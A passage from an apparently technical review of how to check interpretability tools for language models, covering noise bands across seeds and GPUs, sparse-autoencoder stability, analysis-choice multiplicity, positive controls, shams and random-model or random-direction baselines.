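A better test for this case is to sum the full contribution vectors and compare the result with the residual stream, using the relative L2 error. This test doesn't require the total in one direction to be large. It can also reveal errors orthogonal to the refusal direction, which don't affect $R$ but would matter to a researcher who later used the same contributions to study another direction.

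### What a correct total can hide

A correct total does not prove that the individual contributions are correct, because their errors may cancel. In this example, the tool has swapped two heads:

| Component | True contribution | Tool's result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| MLP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The ratio is exactly 1, but the researcher would name the wrong head as the main source of refusal. Comparing full vectors wouldn't reveal the mistake, because swapping two labels leaves the sum unchanged. A real calculation gives errors many more chances to cancel. If the sum for OLMo-3 covers layers 0 to 16 in full, it has 544 heads, 17 MLPs and the starting vector. The contributions also differ in sign. Of the ten heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction, nine pushed towards refusal and one against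 it.

The researcher can narrow down these errors by checking each block separately, so that an error in one layer can't cancel an error in another. Before normalisation, the 32 heads' contributions in a layer should add up to the attention output that a hook captures there.

To check a single head, the researcher can set its output to zero in the model and measure the change in the block's attention output before normalisation. The change should equal the head's recomputed contribution with the sign reversed, apart from rounding. This test would expose the swap between heads A and B.

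When a block's output is normalised, removing a head can have a very different effect from its calculated contribution. In the earlier example, the heads wrote (7, 1) and (1, 7), and the corrected contribution of head 2 to the first entry was 0.125. Without head 2, the block's output is (7, 1), which has a root mean square of 5 and becomes (1.4, 0.2) after normalisation. Removing head 2 therefore raises the first entry from 1 to 1.4, even though its contribution was positive. The contribution is correct for the original run, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the head, because removal also changes the normalisation.

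Chen and colleagues found another gap between contribution and effect when they traced how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right name. Components in the first layer had large contributions on every prompt, including control prompts that removed the task. Components that earlier experiments had shown to matter for the task contributed much less on the control prompts. The reconstruction ratio could not have distinguished the two groups, because both add to the residual stream.

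## Are the readings stable across runs, machines, seeds and analysis choices?

A tool that computes the right quantity can still give a reading that others can't reproduce. The reading may drift over a long session, or depend on the random seed, the type of processor or the researcher's analysis choices. Each cause needs its own test, because a test that varies one usually holds the others fixed.

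### Long sessions

In navi-SAD's Gate 2, ordinary memory grew by 0.7 MiB over 50 generations. At that rate, 10,000 generations would add only 140 MiB. But a tool that grew by the full 128 MiB allowed in the test could add 25 GiB over 10,000 generations and crash before a large study ended. A limit on growth per generation would be more useful.

Project Navi describes Gate 2 as a test for memory leaks. The test doesn't compare readings, so it could miss a tool whose readings depend on what it processed before. For example, a tool might store its readings in a block of memory that it reuses without clearing. If it processes a 12-token prompt with a reading of 0.8 at every token, then a 10-token prompt with a reading of 0.2 at every token, the last two places still hold 0.8. The average over all 12 places is then 0.3 instead of 0.2.

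To test for this, the researcher can run the same reference prompt at the start, middle and end of a long session, with prompts of many different lengths in between. If the plain model gives exactly the same results each time under the same settings, the three sets of readings should be identical.

### Extracting the activations again

Researchers often save activations to disk and analyse them for weeks. A re-extraction test runs the model again on the original text and compares the new activations with the saved ones. It can reveal damaged files, mislabelled records and software changes since the first extraction.

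Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, studied whether activations help predict a model's mistakes when the predictor already has everything visible in the output. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall catalogue numbers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. For each answer, they saved the average activation over the tokens of those numbers, about 70% of the way through the model. When they later reprocessed the answers to repair another part of the data, all 8,664 activation files matched the saved ones element by element.

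The fault that needed repair was in a group of 14 features computed from the output, including the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and it affected almost every record. Some of these log-probabilities were not finite numbers, and the program dropped them before calculating the features. Suppose three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.4 and −6, which average −2.2. If the third becomes non-finite and is dropped, the average is −0.3, and the answer looks far more confident than it was. Rerunning the program would give the same wrong average.

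The activations could be sound even when the log-probabilities were not, because the model computes log-probabilities after its last layer. In a related extraction in the same study, all 870 texts gave finite values at the saved layer and non-finite values at the end of the model. Li and colleagues traced the fault for two texts, and in both it arose inside the last layer.

Repairing the features did not change the study's main conclusion. Before the repair, activations improved error prediction by 0.0016 on the catalogue task and 0.0289 on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the repair, the gains were 0.0028 and 0.0273. But the outcome of one secondary check changed, and the study dropped a planned analysis that relied on a damaged feature. Nobody has yet audited the same features for the study's other model, Llama-3.1-8B.

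Re-extracting a few hundred randomly chosen records is usually enough to find a widespread fault. The researcher should start from the raw text in a new session, on the same type of GPU, and require the new values to match the stored ones exactly. It also helps to count the non-finite values and the tokens that go into each average. Rerunning the same code would repeat any mistakes in it, so someone should also extract a few of the records with separately written code.

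### A noise band for fine-tuning

Many studies compare a model before and after further training and attribute the difference to the training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much of that difference also appears between two runs of the same training recipe. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B for 29 steps on 900 examples of correct function calls, training only a small set of added weights.

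Chen and colleagues' reading depends on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuild the activation from that list. Researchers treat each entry as a feature and hope it has one recognisable meaning. The SAEs in this study have 32,768 features, and at most 50 are active at once. The team used 500 texts to find which layer-14 features tend to be active together with which layer-22 features, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs.

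The distance between two models is 1 minus the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lists each have $N$ pairs and $x$ of them differ, the distance is

$$D = \frac{2x}{N+x}$$

They then repeated the fine-tuning with 20 different seeds.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Distance | Pairs replaced, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned models | 190 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 151–199 |
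| The original and a fine-tuned model | 20 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 294–328 |

The first row shows the noise band, with two runs of the same recipe differing by 150 to 200 pairs. Someone who compared the original with only one fine-tuned model wouldn't see this variation and might try to explain every one of the about 300 changed pairs. But all 20 distances from the original lie well outside the band, so the fine-tuning did have an effect of its own.

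The 190 distances in the band come from only 20 runs, so the strongest guarantee on the probability of getting such a result by luck is $p \le 1/21$, or 4.8%.

If fine-tuning changes the model no more than rerunning the recipe does, the original would be like a twenty-first run. A model is an outlier if it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can be an outlier. If A and B both were, then for any third model C, A would be further from C than B is, and B would be further from C than A is, which is impossible. If each of the 21 models is equally likely to be the outlier, the probability that it is the original is at most 1/21.

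A larger effect does not lower the p-value that a given number of reruns can support. With their first four reruns, Chen and colleagues found that the original was 17.8 standard deviations outside the average distance between runs, but four reruns can support only $p \le 1/5$. Reaching $p \le 0.05$ takes 19 reruns.

### What the band assumes and what it can miss

The argument assumes the 21 models are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change any of the probabilities. This isn't literally true, because every run started from the original model. Chen and colleagues call the assumption a modelling choice.

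A simple geometric example shows why the assumption could matter. Suppose each run moves the model 3 units from the original, at right angles to the movement of every other run. The runs are then 3 units from the original but 4.2 from each other, so the original is in the middle and very unlikely to be the outlier. Finding it outside the band would then be stronger evidence than 1/21 implies. If every run also shared a shift of 2 units, the distance from the original would rise to only 3.6, still less than 4.2, so the band would not reveal a real change shared by all the runs. The distance between lists of feature pairs may not behave like distance in space, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

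A reading inside the band is not evidence of no effect, as the reinforcement-learning results show. The distances from the original to all five reinforcement-learning models were inside the band, but one of those models scored about 0.89 on function-call accuracy, compared with 0.53 for the original. The two results don't conflict, because the feature pairs were measured on general text, not function calls.

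Comparing the two recipes with each other avoids the assumption about the original model. Chen and colleagues also trained four models for 29 steps on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). These models' distances from the original were 0.0317 to 0.0356, compared with 0.0571 to 0.0615 for the first four fine-tuned models. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four put the four largest distances in one group. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of this result would therefore be at most 2/70, or 1/35. The recipes' learning rates also differed by a factor of ten, so we can't tell which part of the recipe mattered.

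Rounding can make a noise band look narrower than it is. At first, Chen and colleagues also compared models using a cosine similarity stored to four decimal places. Across 15 pairs of runs, it took only three values, 0.9989, 0.9990 and 0.9991, with a standard deviation of 0.000046. They divided the change from fine-tuning by this standard deviation and got a score of 30.7, which they later withdrew. They now calculate this score only if the standard deviation is larger than 0.0001, the smallest difference that four decimal places can record.

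### A trend that came from the processor

The first version of the paper reported that the effect of preference training grew with the number of steps. The conclusion came from counting how many of four models lay outside their own noise band after 12, 29 and 60 steps.

| Training steps | Models outside the band, mixed GPU types | Models outside the band, one GPU type |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
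| 29 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 60 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Chen and colleagues had computed the original model's feature pairs on one type of GPU, an L40S, and the trained models' pairs on other types. When they recomputed the original model's pairs on an H200, the distance between the new list and the old one was 0.0367, about the same as between two runs with different seeds. They wrote down a plan for finding the cause, then recomputed four of the old lists on the types of GPU that had first produced them. All four matched bit for bit. When they recomputed the same lists on an H200, the distances from the old versions were 0.03 to 0.037.

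The likely cause is rounding, which can change the order of pairs near the 10,000 cutoff. When every list came from the H200, the trend disappeared, and the claim was withdrawn. The fine-tuning result still held because its smallest distance was about 1.5 times the largest distance in the band.

Bit-for-bit identical readings across runs on one machine don't show how the readings will change on another. The researcher should compute both sides of a comparison on the same type of processor, then repeat a few of the readings on a second type. If the readings differ between processors by as much as the effect, they cannot support a claim about it.

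### Agreement between probes

Retraining a probe from different starting weights takes much less compute than retraining the model. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how badly a model will do on the next token. The main score measures how well the probe's ranking of tokens matches the model's errors, after removing what the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector already predict. A score of zero means the probe adds no information beyond those two measures.

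Carmichael also measures seed agreement, the average rank correlation over all pairs of probes. If $r_{ab}$ is the rank correlation between the outputs of probes $a$ and $b$, which is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order, then for $k$ probes

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{a<b} r_{ab}}{k(k-1)/2}$$

For 20 probes on one layer of GPT-2, the agreement was 0.993 and the scores ranged only from 0.279 to 0.284.

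High agreement between probes trained from different starting weights shows that the training settled, but it is little evidence that the probes found anything useful. These probes are linear, and their training problem has a single best solution, so they should end up close together if training works. Among 14 models that Carmichael compared, Llama 3.2 3B had the highest agreement, 0.998, and the lowest score, 0.091. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as too weak to count as a signal, because random and poorly trained probes can score about that much.

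Probes with similar scores can also disagree about individual tokens. On Gemma 3 1B, the standard deviation of the probes' scores was 0.011, but their agreement was only 0.784. They ranked many tokens differently, so a researcher who used one of them to flag individual tokens would get results that depended on the seed. For Qwen 2.5 14B, four of the seven probes scored near 0.185 and three near 0.251, so their average, 0.214, doesn't describe any of them. A researcher should therefore plot the individual scores and report the agreement as well as the average.

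### Training a sparse autoencoder again

Chen and colleagues used the same SAEs for every model they compared, so their noise band doesn't include the effect of retraining the SAEs, which can be large. In their review of earlier work, they cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. They also cite a 2026 study by Nasermoghadasi, in which 146 features passed a strict significance test, but the strongest of them ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

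Later work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) suggests that the problem is narrower than a 30% overlap implies. The individual features change with the seed, but together they cover much the same space. Suppose one SAE has features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in the first closely matches one in the second, but each pair spans the same plane. A claim that an activation lies in that plane therefore holds for both SAEs, while a claim that "feature 1 represents refusal" holds for only one.

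Some attempts to make features more stable may have worked less well than they seemed. Chen and colleagues cite Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who attribute the apparent stability of one such attempt, the archetypal SAE, to how its training starts and how its stability is measured.

To check a claim about a particular feature, a researcher can train several more SAEs with new seeds and look for the feature with the most similar direction in each. If there is a close match, the researcher should repeat the experiment with it. If there is none, the claim is about one SAE and may reveal little about the model.

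Some findings hold even without trained features. Chen and colleagues replaced their SAE with random directions, keeping the number of features and the share that were active about the same. Fine-tuning was still 16.4 standard deviations from the average distance between reinforcement-learning runs, compared with 15.9 for the trained SAE. The test used only one set of random directions, but it suggests that the evidence of a change doesn't depend on what the SAE learned, although any description of which features changed still does.

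### Choices in the analysis

Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same activations depending on the method they use to read them. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice task, three simple methods of reading Qwen's activations improved error prediction by 0.023 to 0.029. A small neural network improved it by 0.0045, which was not clearly different from zero. Someone who tried only the neural network might have concluded that the activations added nothing.

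Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested a much wider range of choices. The study concerns circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for a particular behaviour. The behaviour was GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the plan before the main run:

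- seven ways of scoring which connections matter
- seven ways of switching a connection off, five of which need altered text, with four kinds of alteration for each
- four measures of how well the remaining circuit performs
- three thresholds for how much performance the circuit must preserve
- two prompt formats and five random seeds

This makes $7 \times (5 \times 4 + 2) \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 18{,}480$ analyses. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a result.

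A fixed program then turned each circuit into a simple statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was small, moderate or large. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses give statement $c$, it is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that disagree. If six of ten analyses give "early" and four give "late", the flip rate is $1 - (30+12)/90$, or 0.53. Mahale's flip rate was 0.7316, far above the plan's threshold of 0.20 for instability. The most common statement, a large circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next most common, a small circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%.

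Mahale then calculated the flip rate among analyses that agreed on one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | 0.5939 | 0.1377 |
| Way of switching connections off | 0.7014 | 0.0302 |
| Way of scoring connections | 0.7018 | 0.0298 |
| Threshold | 0.7070 | 0.0246 |
| Type of altered text | 0.7092 | 0.0224 |
| Prompt format | 0.7232 | 0.0084 |
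| Random seed | 0.7307 | 0.0009 |

Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if researchers agreed on the most influential choice. Seeds selected the prompts in this study, and varying only the seed would have revealed almost none of the disagreement.

Comparing only circuits of the same size reduces the flip rate much more, to 0.2746. But size is a result of the analysis, so researchers can't simply agree on it as they could on a measure of performance. The average is also low partly because all circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement. Without those two sizes, the flip rate is about 0.45.

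The circuits are not arbitrary, since random circuits of the same size had a flip rate of 0.4230. Mahale tested whether different circuits could be different descriptions of the same mechanism by comparing which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but almost all of that agreement would be expected by chance given how often each was right.

The exact flip rate depends on which options Mahale listed. Every surviving analysis counts equally, although an expert might consider some options much better than others. The measures also survived at very different rates, so one of the four measures accounts for 52% of the results. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale leaves open whether the rate would be higher or lower on a larger model.

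For most studies, a smaller version of this test is enough. Before running the main analysis, the researcher lists the options that a competent colleague might choose, such as the layer, the token position, the type of probe and the measure of success. If running every combination would take too long, the researcher can run 100 chosen at random and estimate the share that supports the main conclusion, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. The researcher should report that share, including the analyses that failed to produce a result.

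### Choosing what to repeat

What a researcher should repeat depends on the claim. To claim that a fine-tuning recipe changes a model, they have to repeat the fine-tuning. Testing one fine-tuned model on thousands of extra prompts would measure that model more precisely, but would not show what a second run of the recipe would do.

| Claim | What to repeat | What not to count as independent |
|---|---|---|
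| The probe's result doesn't depend on its starting weights | Training the probe | Tokens given to one probe |
| A recipe changes the model | The whole training run | Pairs of runs |
| Activations predict errors on questions of this kind | The questions | Several answers to one question |
| A feature belongs to the model, not just to one SAE | Training the SAE | Texts given to one SAE |
| The conclusion doesn't depend on the analyst | The analysis, with other reasonable settings | Pairs of analyses |

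Li and colleagues had 8,664 answers to the catalogue task from only 1,508 prompts, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. If the answers to each prompt all gave the same result, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 8,664/1,508.

A noise band also has to include the right sources of variation. Chen and colleagues' first preference-training runs all used the same example order, which left out some of the variation between ordinary runs. When they trained four more models for 29 steps with the order shuffled, the standard deviation of the distances between runs rose from 0.0012 to 0.0019, and the number of models outside the band fell from one to none. The reinforcement-learning band, in contrast, may have been too wide to reveal a small effect,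 because it mixed runs of 100 to 300 steps and included one with a different reward.

Carmichael's narrow range of scores for GPT-2 reflects only changes in the probe's starting weights. Changing how the score controls for the model's confidence has a much larger effect. When Carmichael also controlled for the spread of the output probabilities, the GPT-2 score fell from 0.289 to 0.211, a drop about 16 times the whole range across the 20 seeds.

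### When a stable reading is wrong

Repeating a measurement reveals only the errors that vary between repeats. If every reading is too low by 0.1, the readings will agree with each other, and averaging more of them will give a more precise estimate that is still 0.1 too low.

Carmichael's probes on Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored about 0.15 when trained on 150 tokens for each entry in the activation, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 across seven seeds. The score rose to 0.215 with 600 tokens per entry and to 0.248 with 1,000. The first result was wrong by more than 30 times its standard error because every probe had too little data, which running more seeds could not have revealed.

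A stable and correctly computed number can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model, the most strongly connected 1% of the active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total connection weight, almost the same as the 42.7% in the original model before any reinforcement learning. Shuffling the weights gave only about 33%, so a researcher who looked at the reinforcement-learning model alone could easily have attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning.

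## Does the tool give the right answer where the answer is known?

Running the tool on cases with known answers can reveal errors that repeated measurements can't. The test should include cases with the effect and cases without it, because a tool that always reports the effect would pass if every case had it.

| Control | What the researcher knows | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact known answer | The value the tool should return | The code computes something else |
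| Positive control | The effect is present | The tool is too insensitive to detect it |
| Sham intervention | The tool changed nothing | The result comes from the procedure itself |
| Matched null | Any link with the concept is accidental | Random cases with similar statistics give equally large readings |
| Random or untrained model | The model has learned nothing | The architecture and the input are enough to produce the reading |

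### An answer that must match exactly

*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a tool that arranges tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaces each one with a token drawn from a model's predictions, given the neighbouring tokens. The tool runs two copies of the ring that start with one token different and use the same random numbers and update order. It counts how many positions differ between the copies as they evolve. Before using the tool on language models, Vera Zúñiga tested it on three kinds of simpler system, starting with the strictest test.

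That test uses the Domany–Kinzel automaton, a ring of cells that are each on (1) or off (0). In the version that matters here, a cell turns on with probability $p$ if exactly one of its two neighbours is on, and otherwise turns off. Let the neighbours be $a$ and $b$, let $r$ be a random number that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\oplus$ give 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The cell's new value is then $r(a \oplus b)$. The second copy has neighbours $a'$ and $b'$ but the same $r$, so the difference between the two new values is

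$$r(a\oplus b)\oplus r(a'\oplus b') = r\big[(a\oplus a')\oplus(b\oplus b')\big]$$

The differences therefore follow the same rule as the cells, so a separate program can predict them, and the tool has to match the prediction in every cell. It did so at six values of $p$, with three seeds each, on a ring of 4,096 cells over 1,500 steps. At a setting where the rule doesn't hold, there were 16 mismatches, which shows that the test can fail. A tool that read the wrong neighbours or used the random numbers in the wrong order would almost certainly fail it.

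The next test used simple automata that researchers already classify as ordered, chaotic or in between. The tool separated the ordered automata from the rest but couldn't distinguish between the other two groups, so Vera Zúñiga claims only the first distinction. In the least strict test, the tool recovered the behaviour of systems with known transition probabilities.

Vera Zúñiga withdrew one result because the calibration had used a ring of 512 cells and 200 rounds of updates, while the measurement used 96 cells and 40 rounds. In another error, a function that calculated rank correlations gave tied values different ranks according to their place in the list, so 24 measurements that were all exactly zero appeared to have a correlation of 0.83 with another quantity. Testing the function on a constant list, for which the correlation is undefined, would have exposed the fault in seconds.

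A tool can pass a known-answer test and still measure something other than the model. On language models, Vera Zúñiga's tool found a sharp transition at a temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens) of about 0.44, below which one token took over most of the ring. In one model at a low temperature, that token filled 74.4% of the ring. Adding a single start token to the model's input cut this to 24.1%. Vera Zúñiga concluded that the transition came from the way the ring was set up. The automaton test could not have shown this, because it checks only whether the tool correctly counts what happens in the ring and does not test the cause.

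Researchers can also create data with a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each a 100-entry vector formed by adding about 20 features chosen from 3,200. They set each SAE to have the correct number of features and to use the correct number at once. When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as reasonably good. But BatchTopK, one of the three, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

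All four designs accounted for 71% of the variance when some features were much more common than others, as they are in real models. TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features. Real activations may not be sums of random directions, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many features an SAE finds in a real model.

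### Positive controls and shams

Ferrara's study of whether models can detect when someone has altered their activations shows how controls make a negative result informative. Eight ordinary models did no better than guessing. That could mean the models can't report the change, the change left no trace, or the test wasn't sensitive enough to pick up a correct report.

To test the last explanation, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report this kind of alteration, using 400 random directions, and then tested it on 100 new ones. The trained copy reported all 100 alterations and gave no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs, so the test could register a correct report. Ferrara also trained probes on the activations to check whether the alteration left a trace. They identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in the ordinary Qwen model and 75.0% in Mistral, so the information was available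 in the activations.

The trained model's signal is almost perfect, though, which makes it a very easy positive control. A researcher who expects a weak effect also needs a weak control. The ordinary Qwen model nearly always answered "no change", so the researcher can make one by replacing its answer with the trained model's in a random 5% of altered and unaltered runs. The mixed answers will then identify 5% of alterations with no false alarms, which gives a score of 0.525, where 0.5 is guessing. If the analysis can't distinguish this score from 0.5, it could miss a real ability of that size.

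A sham run goes through the same procedure without the alteration. Without shams, a model that answers "yes" every time would appear to detect every alteration. Ferrara therefore compares the rate of "yes" answers on altered runs, $H$, with the rate on shams, $F$:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 2. If the two rates are equal, $d'$ is zero, however high they are.

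A probe needs its own control because it can score well on a small test set by luck. Ferrara retrained each probe 200 times with shuffled labels and tested it on the same 48 examples. Five percent of these retrained probes scored at least 62.5%, so 60% accuracy from a real probe would not have been evidence of a trace.

The study's original pass mark for this control required even the best shuffled probe to score within 10 percentage points of guessing. This was a bad design because the best score tends to rise with the number of shuffles. For Qwen, the largest departure from guessing was 12.5 points after 5 shuffles and 22.9 after 200. Ferrara reports that the check failed and instead compares the real probe with the whole range of shuffled scores. A percentile of those scores is a better pass mark because more shuffles make it more precise without steadily raising it.

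### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scans with the usual methods. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. It tested thousands of locations, so some were bound to look significant by chance, and the usual methods did not correct for this.

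Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has similar problems. They ran film reviews through a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

The probe succeeds because a network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so the probe can learn that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative. The probe's success does show that the activations contain information that predicts sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

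Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the model. If $T$ is the trained model's score and $T_1,\ldots,T_B$ are the scores of $B$ random copies, then

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b: T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the random copies that score at least as high as the trained model. In their own test with 20 random copies, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were.

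The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it sounds. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to pass at the 5% level. With a correction for testing 12 layers, no layer could have passed. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers, so a test with more copies might well have found a difference.

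The same arithmetic applies to a search through attention heads. Testing all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B at the 5% level would give about 51 false positives if none were related to the concept. The simplest correction divides 5% by 1,024, but reaching a $p$ that small takes at least 20,479 random copies or shuffles. Another method needs fewer shuffles. It records the highest score among all the heads in each shuffle and accepts a head only if its score beats 95% of those highest scores. A few hundred shuffles are usually enough.

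The choice of which parts of the model to randomise determines what the test measures. When Méloux and colleagues tested whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, they kept the model's learned starting vectors and randomised only the layers. The starting vectors already contained some information about location, but by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison measures what the trained layers add, and measuring the effect of training as a whole would have required randomising the starting vectors too.

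Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often do poorly when compared with random baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings SAEs scored about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues kept the models but fixed parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of how interpretable their features are, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. A high score on these measures is therefore not much evidence that an SAE has learned good features. The results don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the restricted SAEs still learned some of their weights.

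Neuroscience's other problems also have close parallels in interpretability. Méloux and colleagues cite cases where research groups reached different conclusions from the same scans, where standard software produced too many false positives, and where small samples exaggerated effects. Neuroscientists also inferred what a person was feeling from which brain area was active, although most areas have several functions. A researcher makes the same kind of inference when they conclude that a model is refusing because a "refusal" direction responds.

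Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". They also want researchers to report the uncertainty of every explanation, test it against other plausible explanations, and ask whether the data could single out one of them at all. For example, if a model has two pathways that can each produce the right answer alone, a circuit containing either one will reproduce the behaviour, and running more prompts won't show which circuit is "the" explanation. They borrow remedies such as preregistration and open data from fields that have had similar crises. The random-network comparison is easy enough for almost any study to use now, while their wider framework is still a proposal.

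### Choosing random directions that make a fair comparison

Many tools work with directions in activation space, so the natural null is a set of random directions, but choosing them fairly is surprisingly hard.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steers models by adding a direction to the residual stream and compares the result with three kinds of control direction. Random directions of the same length test whether any push of that size would have the same effect. Directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels test whether the examples would produce the effect without the intended concept. The third kind is scaled to change unrelated outputs as much as the real direction does, which tests whether the effect is just general disruption. The real directions did substantially better than all three controls.

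The effect of changing a model's activations along a chosen direction needs to be compared with the effect of a random direction, as well as with the unmodified model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead in stories, a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The real direction shifted the outcome by 17.8 to 33.9 points compared with the random one, so the finding held up. A shift of 7 points from the unmodified model would not have supported the finding, because a random direction produced about as much.

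Reblitz-Richardson reports that steering Llama-3.1 along a "harmfulness" direction appeared to reverse 23% of its replies between complying and refusing. A later test on 100 requests also steered the model along 20 random directions of the same length. In that test the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while the more disruptive random directions reversed 61% at one strength and 83% at a higher one. These random directions pushed the model towards the boundary between complying and refusing, where small changes are enough to reverse a reply. The share of reversed replies was therefore a poor measure of whether the model uses the harmfulness direction.

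Directions of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts. For Qwen and Mistral, Ferrara therefore tried to adjust the random directions so that they changed the next-token probabilities as much as the real alteration did. The match was within about 1% for Qwen, but for Mistral the random directions had about 40% more impact than the real alteration. For the other six models, Ferrara matched the directions only on length, so only the Qwen comparison is fully fair.

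Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that two common kinds of random direction have opposite faults. Completely random directions are too easy to beat because they are almost perpendicular to the real one. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, their typical cosine similarity with it is about 0.014. The other kind uses the same examples as the real direction but randomly reverses the sign of each example's contribution. These directions often still contain the concept, which can make them too hard to beat.

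Suppose three examples contribute (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (1, 0). Their average is (1, 0). Reversing the sign of the third changes the average to (0.33, 0), so after rescaling, this "random" direction is identical to the real one. In Luo and colleagues' test on Qwen3-14B, about a quarter of the sign-reversed directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction. All those whose effect exceeded the real direction's average effect had a cosine above 0.8. A researcher who saw only the effects might have concluded that random directions work as well as the real one. Reporting each control direction's cosine with the real direction would prevent that mistake.

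### When known directions score below the null

A third kind of random direction is drawn to match the activations' pattern of variation. This is usually a fairer comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Reblitz-Richardson used it in a test that failed in two ways.

The test measures how much of a direction lies within a subspace. If $P$ projects a direction $d$ onto the subspace, the score is $\lVert Pd\rVert/\lVert d\rVert$. For example, if the direction is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional subspace from directions associated with moral content to find out whether the direction for refusing a request lies within it.

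As a positive control, the programme measured moral directions it had left out when building the subspace. These should have scored well above random directions. At the last token before OLMo-3's answer, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557, so the test did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones. A score of 0.40 for the refusal direction would therefore not have shown that it lacked moral content.

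The cause was that activations at this position vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio measures this. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its perpendicular main directions, then

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 3. Eigenvalues of 98, 1 and 1 give $100^2/(98^2+1+1) = 10{,}000/9{,}606$, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

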